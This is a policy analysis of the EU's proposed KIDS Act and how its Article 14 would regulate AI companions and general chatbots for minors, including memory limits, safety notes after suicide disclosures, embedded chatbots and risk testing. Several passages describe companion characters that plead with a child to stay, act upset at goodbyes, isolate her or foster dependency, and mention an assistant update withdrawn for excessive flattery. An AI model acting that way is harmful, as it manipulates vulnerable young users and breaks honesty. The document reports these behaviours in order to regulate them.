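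"General conversational chatbot" appears to depend on breadth. "Conversational" suggests an exchange in which each reply takes up what came before, unlike a search box or a tool that finishes sentences. "General" suggests that the user can raise almost any subject. The name does not require an emotional element, so an assistant could fit even if its provider had trained it to be impersonal.

### What "accessible to minors" means

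Article 28 of the DSA also applies to services "accessible to minors". According to a recital of that law, a platform is accessible to minors if its terms allow them to use it, if it is aimed at them or used mainly by them, or if the provider otherwise knows that some of its users are minors. If the phrase has the same meaning in the KIDS Act, a chatbot for the general public whose terms allow 16-year-olds to use it would count as accessible to minors.

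A companion app probably could not avoid the duties just by saying "adults only" in its terms, judging by the Commission's reasoning on Article 28 of the DSA. In its 2025 draft guidelines on that article, *Article 28 DSA Guidelines for Public Consultation*, the Commission concluded that a platform remains covered if it declares itself off limits to minors but takes no effective measure to keep them out. It gave pornography sites as an example.

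The phrase could cover many products. *Vier unbequeme Fragen an den Kids Act* (Meineck, 2026) summarises a critique by Michael Veale, a professor of technology law and policy at University College London. Veale argues that, on a strict reading, minors can access workplace software such as Slack or Microsoft Teams, because a school pupil on an internship might use it. The proposal could then treat these products as social networks open to minors. His other examples include the book-review site Goodreads and the running app Strava.

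Veale's examples are about social networks, but the argument also applies to chatbots. A company might give its staff, including the intern, an assistant that drafts emails but will also talk about anything else. An authority would be unlikely to make this its first case, but a lawyer would still have to advise the company on whether the law applies.

Veale would prefer the authorities to name the services that have to comply. The Commission instead proposed broad categories with exemptions. Article 2 would let it exempt further types of services or systems through delegated acts, secondary rules that the Commission adopts and Parliament or the Council can block. A provider with a harmless product would meanwhile have to comply or hope for an exemption.

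The lawyer Peter Caddock warns in Euronews' *The EU Kids Act* (2026) that companies whose services are not aimed at children could also face new duties, although much of the debate is about children's access to social media. He is right about conversational AI, because the category of general conversational chatbots exists to cover assistants like ChatGPT, which is not a children's product.

However, a product would not fall under Article 14 just because minors can access it. Any child can open a bank's mortgage calculator, for example, but it is neither a companion nor a chatbot. Caddock's warning matters more for a company that adds a general assistant to a product meant for adults. A wine shop might add a chatbot to its app to recommend bottles, and because it runs on a general model, the chatbot would also discuss a user's divorce. The company may not think of itself as a provider of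 conversational AI.

### Six products

The table gives the likeliest answer for six kinds of product. "Open" means that a reasonable lawyer could argue either way.

| Product | AI companion? | General conversational chatbot? | Would Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI or Replika | Yes | Possibly | Yes, unless effective measures keep minors out |
| ChatGPT | Open | Yes | Yes |
| Snapchat's My AI | Open | Very likely | Very likely |
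| School tutoring bot | Probably not | Open | Open |
| Talking character in a video game | Open | Probably not | Open |
| Shop's customer-service bot | No | Probably not | Probably not |

In May, Parliament's researchers named two companion platforms, Character.AI and Replika. Both are plainly designed for talking to a character that the user chooses or creates. Some characters on Character.AI are language teachers or quiz hosts, but that hardly changes the service's purpose.

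The harder question for Replika and Character.AI is whether minors can access them. Replika's terms limit it to adults, and Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. If such measures worked, these companions could fall outside Article 14, while ChatGPT, which allows teenagers, would stay within it. Otherwise, their makers would have the same duties as other companies. The Italian authority found that Replika's maker had not checked ages sufficiently, which is a reason not to rely on a stated age limit alone.

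ChatGPT is the standard example of a general conversational chatbot, and OpenAI's terms allow use from 13 with a parent's permission. Whether it is also an AI companion depends on how the definition treats actual use. In *Intimate Functionality*, McStay (2026) criticises a British plan to ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s, arguing that teenagers overwhelmingly turn to ChatGPT and treat it as a confidant rather than a romantic partner. ChatGPT would be a companion if the definition were based on that use, but probably not if it were based on the product's purpose, unless OpenAI promoted it as company.

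Snapchat's My AI answers questions on all sorts of subjects, so it is very likely a general chatbot. It is arguably also a companion, because it appears in the user's list of chats alongside real friends. Olunrewaju finds that companionship and emotional support are common uses of chatbots inside social apps.

The limits on displaying embedded chatbots might not apply to Snapchat's My AI. They would not cover messaging apps, which the proposal excludes, and Snapchat is partly a messaging app, though it also recommends public videos. If its owner persuaded an authority that Snapchat was mainly for messaging, My AI would still have to meet the other duties of Article 14, but perhaps not the display limits.

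Whether a school tutoring bot counts as an AI companion depends partly on whether it is "general". A bot that explains fractions and refuses all other subjects is hard to call general, and its purpose is teaching. A bot with a friendly character and an underlying model that will discuss anything is much closer to ChatGPT. The proposal also exempts government services and some non-profit educational services, so a bot run by an education ministry might be exempt while a commercial bot with identical replies would not be. The classification matters because Article 14 would restrict conversational memory, which a tutoring bot needs to keep track of a pupil's earlier mistakes.

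A video-game character that recites scripted lines is not conversational AI, but one that runs on a language model might be. If it talks only about the game's story, it is not a general chatbot, and its purpose is to move that story along. But some games are largely about befriending or romancing their characters. A character that remembers the player and complains when they leave does much the same thing as Lena's app.

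An AI character in a game could still count as a companion, since the proposal expressly covers AI companions embedded in games. The proposal also uses the term "online game" broadly. According to Meineck, it includes games that people download and play offline. California's law on companions is clearer and exempts most AI characters in video games, according to *Leveling Up Regulation*. A similar exemption in the EU would help studios, but it would need careful limits to prevent companion companies from qualifying by adding minor game features to their apps.

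A shop's customer-service bot is the least likely of the six to have duties under Article 14. Its purpose is to track parcels and handle returns, and nobody markets it as company. There is some doubt because the underlying model can do much more. In December 2023, visitors to a Californian car dealer's website got its ChatGPT-based assistant to write computer code. Such a bot might count as general under a definition based on capability, though not under one based on purpose. Several American bills avoid the problem by excluding narrow-topic or business tools, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026). Dreyer's list of exemptions in the EU proposal does not include customer service. To be safe, a shop could restrict its bot to questions about its orders.

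### Are there really two categories?

ChatGPT is an example that supports Roeingh's objection that the split between the two definitions has little legal significance. OpenAI would have the same duties under Article 14 whether or not ChatGPT counts as a companion when people use it as a confidant.

The Future of Life Institute, however, welcomes the decision to bring both kinds of product within "a single child protection framework", because such systems engage children in uniquely personal ways. Commissioner Virkkunen's promise about "human friends" also covered both chatbots and assistants, according to Euractiv's report of the launch.

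Usage figures also support covering more than companion apps. The French survey behind Galissaire's figure on children who confide in AI questioned 970 people aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents in June 2026. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while the parents' estimates put the share at 26%. A law limited to companion apps would miss products that many of these children already use, which makes such a limit hard to defend, although the survey does not show that confiding in a chatbot harms them.

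These arguments support covering both companions and general chatbots, but the Commission could have done that by attaching the duties to a single definition of conversational AI. The better argument for two definitions is that each covers products the other would miss. A law on general chatbots alone might not apply to a romantic character that will only talk about the relationship, and a law on companions alone might leave out a plain assistant that isn't meant for companionship. Two definitions also make it pointless for a companion company to rebrand its product as an assistant.

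Roeingh is therefore right about the border between the categories, but that does not mean legislators could delete either definition without losing something. In substance, the proposal's separate category is conversational AI as a whole. AI companions are the part of that category that worries the Commission most, and the term describes that worry better than it identifies a group of companies with their own rules.

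The distinction between AI companions and general assistants now has little legal effect, but that could change during the negotiations. Parliament's 2025 resolution requested an age limit for companions, not for general assistants. If members wrote such a limit into the KIDS Act, whether a 14-year-old could open a ChatGPT account would depend on whether ChatGPT counted as a companion. The Commission could have a similar effect if it used its power to exempt types of systems for general chatbots but not for companions. Either change would give OpenAI a strong reason to argue that ChatGPT is not a companion, even if users confide in it.

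## How would children's access to AI companions differ from access to social media?

The proposal would set fixed age limits for accounts on social networks and video-sharing platforms. It has no such limits for AI companions and relies instead on parents' permission and the design duties in Article 14. A 12-year-old could therefore talk to a companion with a parent's permission, but could not have an Instagram account even if both parents agreed.

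### The age tiers for social media and video

Article 6 would forbid social networks and video-sharing platforms from giving accounts to anyone under 15 if the service poses a risk to young users. Dreyer lists features, any one of which would make a service risky: livestreaming to an open audience, contact with strangers, recommendations that rely on profiling, suggestions from outside the user's own subscriptions, and incentives for heavy use. Every large platform has at least one of these features, and small companies get no exemption, so the limit would apply to almost all of these services.

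From 15, teenagers could open accounts themselves, and the safety-by-design rules would still protect them until they turned 18. Galissaire writes that they would not need a parent's permission. But Dreyer points out that the KIDS Act does not change the GDPR's consent rule, so some teenagers, such as 15-year-olds in Germany, would still need a parent to agree to the data processing.

At 13 and 14, a child could have only a "mini account", which a parent would set up and the child would reach through the parent's account, according to Smalley. Parents would approve new contacts in advance and could limit their number. The child could use the service for at most one hour a day, a limit parents could lower but not raise. Dreyer describes the cap as applying to each service separately, so a 14-year-old with mini accounts on three platforms could spend three hours a day on them.

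Children under 13 generally could not have accounts. The exception is for video-sharing services designed for younger children. From the age of three, a child could watch these through a parent's account for up to an hour a day, with search and recommendations switched off. The provider would first have to publish a risk assessment. LaCasse says accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds would be restricted to child-friendly video, but Smalley and Dreyer both apply that restriction to children under 13, so LaCasse's article has probably merged two age tiers.

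All of these limits apply to accounts. Under Article 6, a child could still watch YouTube without logging in, and only the general design rules would apply to that viewing.

### A parent's permission instead of an age limit

The proposal contains no general ban on AI companions for children under 13. According to Galissaire, Article 14 would instead require parental tools that enable and control these children's access. The word "enable" suggests that the companion stays off until a parent turns it on, which would be stricter than optional settings that parents can ignore.

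At the launch, von der Leyen said the Act would put parents "back in the driving seat", LaCasse reports. That is a fair description of the rule for companions, but it fits the rule for social media less well, because the Act would overrule a parent who thought a 12-year-old was ready for an account.

Galissaire discusses the parental tools in connection with under-13s but does not say whether older teenagers would need them too. If the requirement applied until age 18, a 16-year-old could open a TikTok account alone but would need a parent's help to use ChatGPT.

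Lena, the invented girl with the companion app, installed it at 13. The table shows what the proposal would let her do at three other ages.

| Lena's age | Social network | Video-sharing platform | AI companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | No account | Children's services only, through a parent's account, one hour a day | Yes, if a parent enables it |
| 14 | Mini account, one hour a day | Mini account, one hour a day | Yes, but a parent may have to enable it |
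| 16 | Her own account, with design protections | Her own account, with design protections | Yes, with design protections; a parent's role is unclear |

The difference is perhaps most striking at 14. If Lena chatted with an AI character inside Instagram, the time would presumably count towards her daily hour. She could talk to a similar character in a separate app all evening, because the Article 14 duties that Roeingh and Galissaire list include no daily limit. Her parents could set one if the parental tools applied at her age and allowed it.

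At 12, Lena would face a stricter rule for companions than for social media in only one respect. She could watch videos without an account or anyone's permission, but she would need a parent's permission to use a companion at all.

The social media rules also loosen as a child grows up, while the design duties for companions would be the same for all minors. Roeingh notes that one design may affect a 10-year-old differently from a 17-year-old. A provider could build a more cautious version for younger children, and the duty to assess risks might lead it to do so, but the proposal does not appear to set age bands for companions.

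Under the proposal, embedded chatbots could not switch on automatically, though minors could still choose to use them. *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised the proposal as one that would switch off AI chatbots for minors, which may be a shortened version of this rule. The summary overstates the proposal if it means that no minor could use them.

### Would the rule on compulsive use cover companions?

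Article 9 would prohibit designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors, so an authority would not have to prove a company's intent. Besides autoplay and expiring rewards, Galissaire lists endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that draw minors back to the service, and rewards for posting or livestreaming.

According to Galissaire, the article banning addictive features names social media and video-sharing platforms, so it would not cover a separate companion app. LaCasse writes that the ban would also apply to AI companions and chatbots. Galissaire's reading is more reliable because she gives the scope of this specific article, while LaCasse describes the design requirements as one package.

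Article 14 would still restrict companions, under its own test. Suppose Lena's app sends her a notification at eleven at night in which her character says it misses her. Article 9 would bar Instagram from using notifications like that. The companion app could break Article 14, because the message simulates a relationship in a way that may create emotional dependency.

Now suppose the app counts how many days in a row Lena has opened it and takes away a prize if she skips one, without any character saying anything. Article 9 would forbid a counter like this on a social network. Under Article 14, the company could argue that the part on emotional dependency doesn't apply because a counter doesn't simulate a relationship.

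Galissaire writes that the duties for AI services include measures on "potentially addictive designs", so another provision may cover the counter. If none does, the same counter would be illegal in one app on Lena's phone and legal in another.

### What happened to the limit of 15 for chatbots?

The draft that Reuters described three days before the launch seemed much tougher on chatbots, because it set the same age limit of 15 for them as for social media, except for supervised use. According to TechSpot's account of the draft, children aged 3 to 12 could use only child-friendly services, through accounts their parents fully controlled. Children under three would have no access.

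The published text keeps most of the age limits in the Reuters report. Children could have their own accounts from 15 and supervised accounts at 13 and 14, and children's video services would have a minimum age of three. But Article 6 applies these limits only to social networks and video-sharing platforms, and the reported limit of 15 for chatbots and games is gone.

The change from the reported draft may be smaller than it sounds, because that draft allowed supervised use. Barring children from chatbots unless a parent supervises them is not very different from letting them in once a parent has enabled access. If the parental tools in the published text also apply at 13 and 14, reporters may have described as a ban much the same rule that Galissaire describes as permission. If the tools apply only below 13, the Commission dropped a real restriction on 13- and 14-year-olds.

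Meineck's summary of the leaked draft doesn't mention chatbots, which weakly suggests that any limit for them had already been dropped by 16 September. But the summary is only a few sentences long and could easily have left such a limit out.

On its web page for the proposal, the European Commission justifies the limit of 15 by citing the risks on "certain" social networks and video platforms and the benefits of a single age across the EU. It gives no reason there for leaving chatbots out, and Galissaire was still asking for one in November. The page describes a limit on accounts for "those specific platforms and systems", although the only systems it has mentioned are AI systems. The phrase could be left over from a version that covered chatbots or just be loose wording.

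### What the French survey found

The polling company YouGov carried out the June survey of French children and parents for the think tank interface. Galissaire, who works at interface, used the results to question the different age rules.

Among the 11- and 12-year-olds, 16% said they regularly used AI companions, and 23% said they regularly used generative AI inside social media, such as Snapchat's My AI. Most of these services' terms already restrict access for children under 13, but this has evidently not kept many children out.

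These percentages come from a fairly small sample. If YouGov spread its 970 children evenly over the ages from 11 to 17, about 280 of them were 11 or 12, and 16% of that group is about 45 children. The sampling error would be roughly four percentage points either way. The sample is large enough to show that companion use is not rare at this age, but too small to conclude much from the difference between 16% and, say, 13%.

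The survey also asked teenagers whether they spent more time on these tools than they would like. Among users of AI companions, 59% said yes, compared with 57% for AI inside social media and 45% for general-purpose tools. Galissaire warns against reading this as addiction, since the answers are self-reported feelings and not diagnoses. She still thinks the gap between companions and general-purpose tools deserves attention. One would expect a gap in that direction, since companions are made for continuing conversation.

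She also reports that 92% of the teenagers who used generative AI spent more time than they liked on at least one kind of tool. This figure is harder to interpret. No more than 59% said this about any of the three kinds above, so the total can be that high only if most of the teenagers use several kinds and overuse different ones. The survey also covered voice assistants such as Siri, which may explain part of the total. The figures for each kind of tool are probably a better guide.

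Half of the regular companion users reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all teenagers surveyed. The 38% includes the regular users, so the gap between them and the other teenagers must be somewhat wider. If one teenager in six used companions regularly, the rate among the others would be about 36%.

But the survey took place once, so it cannot show whether companion use or feeling worse came first. A companion might make a teenager feel worse, or a teenager who already feels bad might look for someone to talk to at night. Galissaire raises the second possibility herself. Age could also explain part of the gap if, for example, older teenagers used companions more and felt worse. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same children over time, ideally starting before they first used a companion.

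Self-reports can also be inaccurate because a 12-year-old may not be sure whether an app is an AI companion or an ordinary chatbot, and may be reluctant to admit confiding in it. The 14% of young users who said they confided in one could therefore be an undercount. The results also come from only one country. Teenagers reported benefits too, with 89% of those who knew generative AI naming at least one, such as finding information or getting help with schoolwork.

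The parents' answers are the most relevant to the proposal, because Article 14 would give parents a large role. Only 32% of parents felt sufficiently supported in helping their children with generative AI, and 42% said they received no support. Among parents whose children used it, 44% were not at ease with that use.

Galissaire concludes that the companies designing the systems should be mainly responsible, and the figures support her conclusion. A switch that is off by default would help even parents who don't know what their child is using, provided the company knows that the user is a child. Parents would then have to decide, with little information, whether a particular companion is suitable, and could easily approve one that looks like a homework helper.

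### Does the difference need more evidence?

Galissaire objects that the proposal bars young children from social media but allows them to use conversational AI. She accepts that the two carry different risks and may need different safeguards, and she does not call for a ban on AI companions for under-13s. But she argues that the decision to treat them differently should rest on evidence, not assumptions about which technology is more dangerous.

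The Commission's own criteria support her objection. Most of the risky features that Dreyer lists for Article 6 involve strangers, livestreams or feeds, and Lena's app has none of those. But it does have incentives for heavy use, and that feature alone would trigger the limit for a social network. The Article 6 risk criteria therefore cannot explain why the article does not cover companions.

The Commission's expert panel and Parliament each favoured the same age threshold for social media and AI companions. The panel wanted no unsupervised use of either below 13, MLex reported, and Parliament had asked for a common age of 16. According to Schaefer, the panel would have let parents consent to social media use by under-13s. The proposal's rule for companions is quite close to that advice, but on social media the Commission went further and removed the parents' choice. Both decisions need explaining,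 and the social media rule needs evidence at least as much as the companion rule does.

Galissaire's figures from the French survey show that young children use AI companions and that some users are uneasy about the time they spend on them. The survey found that 59% of companion users want to spend less time on them, but Galissaire reports no figures for ordinary social media feeds, so the survey can't show whether the share would be higher or lower for TikTok. It also doesn't show that companions are as risky as social media, or that an age limit would help.

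There is a decent case for treating AI companions and social media differently, though the Commission does not make it on its web page. One reason is that a companion's provider has more control over what a child sees. A social network cannot decide in advance what millions of strangers will write to a 12-year-old, so keeping the child off the network is one of the few reliable protections. A companion's provider controls the model, the character and the app, so although it can't predict every reply, it can change how the product behaves for all children at once. Design rules should therefore achieve more with companions than with social media, if providers follow them.

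Strict limits may also push children towards less regulated services, the panel warned in its report. It pointed to Australia, where as many as 85% of young people got round the social media ban for under-16s, according to a study that Schaefer cites. Margraf, Brandhorst and colleagues (2026), in *Europäische Union*, a collection of expert statements from the Science Media Center Germany, welcomed the Commission's approach but were unsure that it could work in practice. The law firm CMS, writing about a possible British ban on chatbots for minors, adds that bad-faith providers could take advantage of children who gain access illicitly.

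CMS says the worry about circumvention applies to AI as much as to social media, so this argument alone doesn't justify treating them differently. However, a ban on companions could have worse side effects than a ban on social media. A 12-year-old gains little from joining an obscure social network because none of her friends are there, whereas an obscure companion app works as well for a child on her own as a famous one does. If a law barred her from the well-known companion apps, she could easily move to a careless competitor.

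A ban might also weaken the incentive to make companions safe for young children. Schaefer quotes Galissaire as saying in July that restricting only children's access to social media "weakens the incentive to redesign products". The same reasoning supports the Commission's approach to companions, because providers have to design for 12-year-olds as long as they can be lawful users. Galissaire's two positions are compatible, since she could well prefer safer design to age limits for both products, but her July argument is one of the better answers to her November question.

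There is also no clear line between companions and general assistants. Banning both for under-13s would take away the general assistants that many 11- and 12-year-olds use every week, probably often for ordinary things like homework. If the ban covered only companions, its scope would depend on where the line was drawn, and children could still confide in ChatGPT.

These arguments make it reasonable not to ban companions for children under 13, at least until someone has compared the risks properly. They are much weaker reasons for limiting a 14-year-old to an hour a day on Instagram while setting no limit on companions, or for leaving companions out of Article 9. A daily cap could cut off a pupil halfway through an essay if it also covered ChatGPT. Extending Article 9 to conversational AI would deprive children of very little, since homework assistants don't need rewards that expire overnight.

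## What would providers have to build, test and monitor?

The proposal sets no minimum age for AI companions, so most of a child's protection would have to come from Article 14. The article would limit how a chatbot behaves, what it carries over from one conversation to the next, and how it appears inside a social network or game. It would also require providers to look for risks before and after release.

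The rules would also affect adults. Galissaire explains that the duties in Chapter III apply unless the provider has established through age assurance that the user is over 18. A company would have to check a user's age or treat that user as a minor, rather than wait until it learned that someone was 13. A 45-year-old who declined to prove his age would presumably get the children's version of ChatGPT, which by default could not draw on his earlier chats. This would give companies a strong commercial reason to check ages.

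### Simulated relationships

Article 14(1)(a) would require providers to avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The word "likely" suggests that an authority would not have to prove what a provider intended.

A feature is something the company builds, such as a "friendship level" that rises the more Lena chats. A behaviour is something the chatbot does in conversation, whether or not anyone planned it. If Lena's character begs her not to go to bed, the company could not defend itself by saying that no programmer wrote the sentence.

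Some behaviours are fairly easy to recognise in a transcript. Roeingh mentions a bot that acts upset when the child leaves, one that presents itself as irreplaceable, and one that pulls the child away from other people. A company can instruct its model not to do these things and have a second model check each reply before Lena sees it. It is much harder to judge ordinary warmth, or to tell when attachment becomes dependency.

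BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a joint report with the SciencesPo law clinic, names memory, affective mirroring (matching the user's mood), human-like design and constant availability as the four features that make a companion feel like a relationship. Article 14 would cover them unevenly. It has a separate rule for memory, and mirroring or human-like design could breach Article 14(1)(a) if the provider took them far enough.

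Constant availability fits the wording badly, because a search engine is also always available and does not simulate a relationship by being so. Yet constant availability is a large part of why a companion can be easier to lean on than a friend. A provider could switch the character off at night for minors, but none of the duties that Roeingh and Galissaire list clearly requires this.

### How a chatbot remembers

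A language model on its own normally keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. When Lena sends a message, the app gives the model a block of text containing instructions about the character, the conversation so far and her new message. The model writes its reply using that block and what it learned in training. Most of what looks like memory comes from other text that the app selects and adds to the block.

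The current conversation is the simplest case. The app includes everything that Lena and the character have written since the chat began, up to a limit called the context window. When a chat exceeds the limit, the app drops the oldest messages or replaces them with a summary.

Many apps also keep notes. During a chat, a program picks out facts, such as that Lena is 13 and has quarrelled with a friend, and saves them in a short file. The app adds this file to the block the next time she opens a chat. The notes can include conclusions she never stated, such as "seeks reassurance late at night".

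With retrieval, the app stores the old chats themselves. It converts each stored passage and each new message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the new message. If Lena writes "she ignored me again", the search can bring up the quarrel from three weeks ago even though the wording was different, and the app puts that passage into the block.

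A company can also train its model on old conversations. Training changes how the model responds to everyone and is a poor way to recall a particular child's conversation, but it still uses what children wrote.

| Kind of memory | What the model receives | Would Article 14(1)(b) restrict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The messages since the chat began | Apparently not |
| Stored notes | A short file of facts and conclusions | Yes, by default |
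| Retrieval of old chats | Passages from earlier conversations | Yes, by default |
| Training on old chats | Nothing extra, but the model itself has changed | Unclear |

### What the memory rule would change

According to Roeingh, Article 14(1)(b) would prevent a chatbot from using information or analysis derived from a minor's previous interactions in later conversations. If the rule did not cover analysis, the company could delete its record of the quarrel but keep its conclusion that Lena seeks reassurance at night, which is more useful for keeping her in the app.

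Recital 32 gives two reasons for the rule, that sensitive information builds up and that harmful patterns are reinforced, and both apply to Lena. After two months of evening conversations, the company holds what amounts to her diary. If her notes mostly record unhappy evenings, the character will keep returning to what made her unhappy. Roeingh adds that memory makes the relationship feel continuous, because a companion that recalls a favourite song seems to know the user.

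The rule deals with the second reason better than the first. Roeingh and Galissaire describe it as restricting the use of old conversations but not their storage, so the company could keep Lena's diary on its servers as long as the character did not draw on it. The GDPR governs how long the company may store the diary.

Both also describe the restriction as a default, which means someone can change it, and its effect depends largely on who that is. If Lena could change it herself, the app might greet her with "Shall I remember you?", and most children would probably say yes. The rule would then achieve little, unless an authority decided that such a request, made in the character's voice, was a simulated relationship under Article 14(1)(a). If only a parent could change the setting, memory would become one more decision for parents who may not know much about the product.

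Another weak point is the idea of a "later" conversation. A companion app may have a single, endless thread with each character, whereas assistants such as ChatGPT let the user start a new chat for each subject. Suppose Lena and her character together write 3,000 words an evening. After 60 evenings the thread contains 180,000 words, or roughly 240,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Some current models accept a million tokens. The provider could give the model the whole thread every time and argue that it was all one conversation.

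Legislators could close this gap by defining when a conversation ends, for instance after some hours without a message. An American bill, the *Youth AI Privacy Act*, uses the age of the data instead. According to a summary from Senator Markey's office, chatbots could use only recently collected data to personalise replies to a minor. This test also works for a thread that never ends, though "recently" would need a definition. It is more permissive, because a character could bring up a quarrel from yesterday's conversation, but not one from months ago.

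A profile form raises a similar problem. If Lena types her hobbies and worries into an "About me" page, the company could argue that this information comes from a form, not from an earlier interaction. That argument would be weak if the character had asked her to fill in the page.

### A child who mentions suicidal thoughts

The memory rule has an exception when safety requires the information. To show why it is needed, Roeingh gives the example of a child who discloses suicidal thoughts one evening and returns the next day.

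Suppose Lena writes on Tuesday night that she sometimes wishes she wouldn't wake up. The memory rule makes no difference that night, because the message is part of the current conversation. On Wednesday she opens a new chat and writes "can't sleep again". A system that can't access Tuesday's message will probably treat this as ordinary sleeplessness and suggest putting the phone away. If it can access the message, it has good reason to ask her directly how she is and show her a helpline.

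The exception helps on Wednesday only if the company stored something on Tuesday. It could store the whole conversation, which preserves the most context. But warning signs are often clear only in hindsight. If Lena mentioned on Monday that she had given her guitar to a cousin, no program would have marked that as dangerous at the time. To have that remark available on Wednesday, the company would have to store every minor's conversations.

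At the other extreme, the company could store only a date and a level of concern. This would keep very little information about Lena, but on Wednesday the system would have no details of what had happened. A short note seems the better compromise. It could record what she disclosed, whether she mentioned a plan and what help the app offered.

The company would also have to keep this note from the character. A separate safety program could read it on Wednesday and change the instructions for that chat. If the character could read it too, it might tell Lena on Friday that it had been worrying about her all week, and the safety record would then strengthen her attachment to the character. The note should also expire, perhaps after some weeks without further signs of danger, though clinicians would need to say how long is sensible.

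Most of these notes would probably concern children who were not in danger. An app might have 50,000 users under 18, of whom 50 are at serious risk in a given week. If its detection program flagged 90% of those 50 and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would produce 45 correct notes and about 500 mistaken ones. Many of the mistaken notes might be about song lyrics or an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. Finding the 45 children justifies some mistakes, but each mistaken note is a false record about a child's mental health, and Recital 32 warns about the accumulation of sensitive information.

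Notes about a child's health would also need a legal basis under the GDPR. A company that wanted to keep its old memory system could interpret "safety" broadly. Bullying, eating disorders and contact with an abusive adult are all safety matters, so it could claim to need notes on nearly everything. An authority could reasonably ask it to justify each type of note and to show that no other part of the product reads the notes.

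The exception permits the company to store information but does not appear to require it. A cautious company could comply fully with the memory rule by storing nothing, and so miss what Lena meant on Wednesday.

Article 14 doesn't seem to set rules for how chatbots respond to a crisis. The duties that Roeingh and Galissaire list don't require a chatbot to show a helpline, alert a parent or bring in a human when a child mentions suicide. The duty to evaluate risks could fill part of this gap, since a provider whose tests showed that its chatbot answered such messages badly could hardly claim to have dealt with the risk. But that is an indirect way to address the most serious danger these products pose, and a direct duty would also be clearer for companies.

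### Chatbots inside other apps

Children also come across AI characters in apps they installed for another reason. Roeingh reports that the proposal would forbid providers to activate these embedded chatbots automatically, display them prominently or encourage minors to use them, and would require an easy opt-out.

The proposal's rule targets launches like that of Snapchat's My AI. In April 2023, Snapchat gave the chatbot to all its users, pinned it to the top of their chat lists, and at first let only paying subscribers remove it. If the rule had applied to Snapchat then, the launch would have breached nearly every part of it.

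Later cases would be less clear. A platform might put a chatbot icon in its search bar, which a child touches many times a day. The icon might be small, but its position would be very prominent. The word "encourage" applies more easily to a notification or a reward for the first chat than to a search page that offers to pass an unanswered question to the chatbot.

The rule applies to embedded systems, so a separate companion app could still promote itself. Instagram could not push its own chatbot on Lena, but nothing in the rule obviously stops it from showing her an advertisement for another company's chatbot. It is also unclear who is responsible when a game studio embeds a character that another company runs. The studio controls the screen and the other company controls the replies, so each can comply with only part of Article 14.

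### One app goes through compliance

The company behind Lena's app has 80 employees and, we assume, rents its language model from a larger developer. The company would start with a design review, listing every feature and character behaviour and checking each against Article 14.

The company would have to remove the character's plea at bedtime and the late notification that it misses her, and turn the notes file off by default. It might rename the "friendship level" and tie it to finished stories instead of time spent, though an authority could still find that the level simulates a relationship. The company can change the model's instructions, filter its replies or rent a different model, but it cannot easily remove an agreeable manner that comes from training, which the developer controls.

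A provider would then have to carry out a risk evaluation before placing the system on the market. A second model could play a lonely 12-year-old and talk to the character for 60 simulated evenings, and the test could be repeated many times with different invented children. This is a better method than reading single replies, which would not be enough. However, simulated children may behave differently from real ones, and the test measures only what the character does, not how a child comes to feel about it.

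A low error rate in these tests can still mean a high risk over many conversations. Suppose the character pleads with the user to stay in 4% of goodbyes, and each goodbye carries the same independent risk. Over 60 evenings, Lena would have about a 91% chance of hearing at least one plea (1 − 0.96^60), and on average she would hear between two and three. To bring the chance of hearing any below 10%, the company would have to cut the rate to about 1 in 570 goodbyes.

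Memory is easier to test. A tester tells the character on Monday that her rabbit is called Pepper, then starts a new chat on Tuesday and asks for the rabbit's name. The character should not be able to answer. The tester should also try hints, because a system might not give the name but still steer the conversation towards rabbits. An authority could run the same test from outside the company. The crisis test should check that information about a simulated child's suicidal thoughts still reaches the safety program the next day but does not appear in the character's small talk.

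The company would keep the results, since it might have to show them to an authority. According to Euractiv's summary, the proposal would require tech giants to prove that their services are safe by design. For a companion app, the written evaluation would be most of that proof, because without records of what the company tested and what it changed as a result, an authority would have to rely almost entirely on the company's assurances.

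Monitoring begins once the app is on the market. The company could track how many minors chat after midnight, how use changes over months, what parents complain about and how often the safety program intervenes. It would probably also need to read a sample of conversations. The memory rule does not seem to prevent this, because studying old chats to find risks is different from feeding them into the next one. But staff or software would still be looking through children's private conversations, so the company should remove names and limit who has access.

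Providers need to monitor their chatbots because an update can suddenly change how they behave. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the assistant excessively flattering. The company's tests had not flagged this as a reason to stop the release. Lena's company faces the same risk whenever its supplier replaces the rented model. A sensible reading of Article 14 would require a new evaluation after a change of that size, but probably not after every small correction. Companies release updates every few weeks, so it would help if negotiators specified which changes require a new evaluation.

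### Small companies and the cost of compliance

Micro and small enterprises would not have to monitor risks after release. The EU usually defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, so Lena's company is too large to qualify. Roeingh notes that the exemption applies only to monitoring. Even the smallest developer would still have to design its product according to Article 14, limit memory and evaluate risks before release. The DSA is more lenient with small platforms and, as Galissaire describes, exempts them from Article 28 altogether.

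The exemption nevertheless looks badly targeted, because monitoring is the duty most likely to reveal harm that builds up slowly. A company's size is also a poor guide to how many children use its product. A companion app that rents its model could have a million users and only 20 employees. If 5% of those users paid €8 a month, its yearly revenue would be €4.8 million. The company would count as small and would not have to monitor its users.

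Legislators could base the exemption on the number of users, or remove it once an app's audience passed a certain size. The DSA already does something similar, since its duties for very large platforms apply even to those with few employees.

The day after the launch, Euronews' *Could the EU KIDS Act unwittingly widen the transatlantic AI divide?* (2026) reported an industry insider's warning that more digital rules could make it harder for smaller European developers to compete.

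The worry is plausible, and the exemption does not fully resolve it. Some evaluation costs barely depend on the company's size. If a proper evaluation cost €200,000, a developer with a turnover of €4 million would spend 5% of it, and one with a turnover of €4 billion would spend 0.005%. The small developer would have to pay this before earning anything from the product. A large company can also absorb a delay of several months, while a start-up might run out of money.

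The transatlantic part of the argument is weaker. American providers would have the same duties towards users in the EU, so the disadvantage comes from being small, not European. A small American company would face it too, although it could grow at home first. One EU regulation is also cheaper to follow than different laws in 27 countries, if governments would otherwise write their own.

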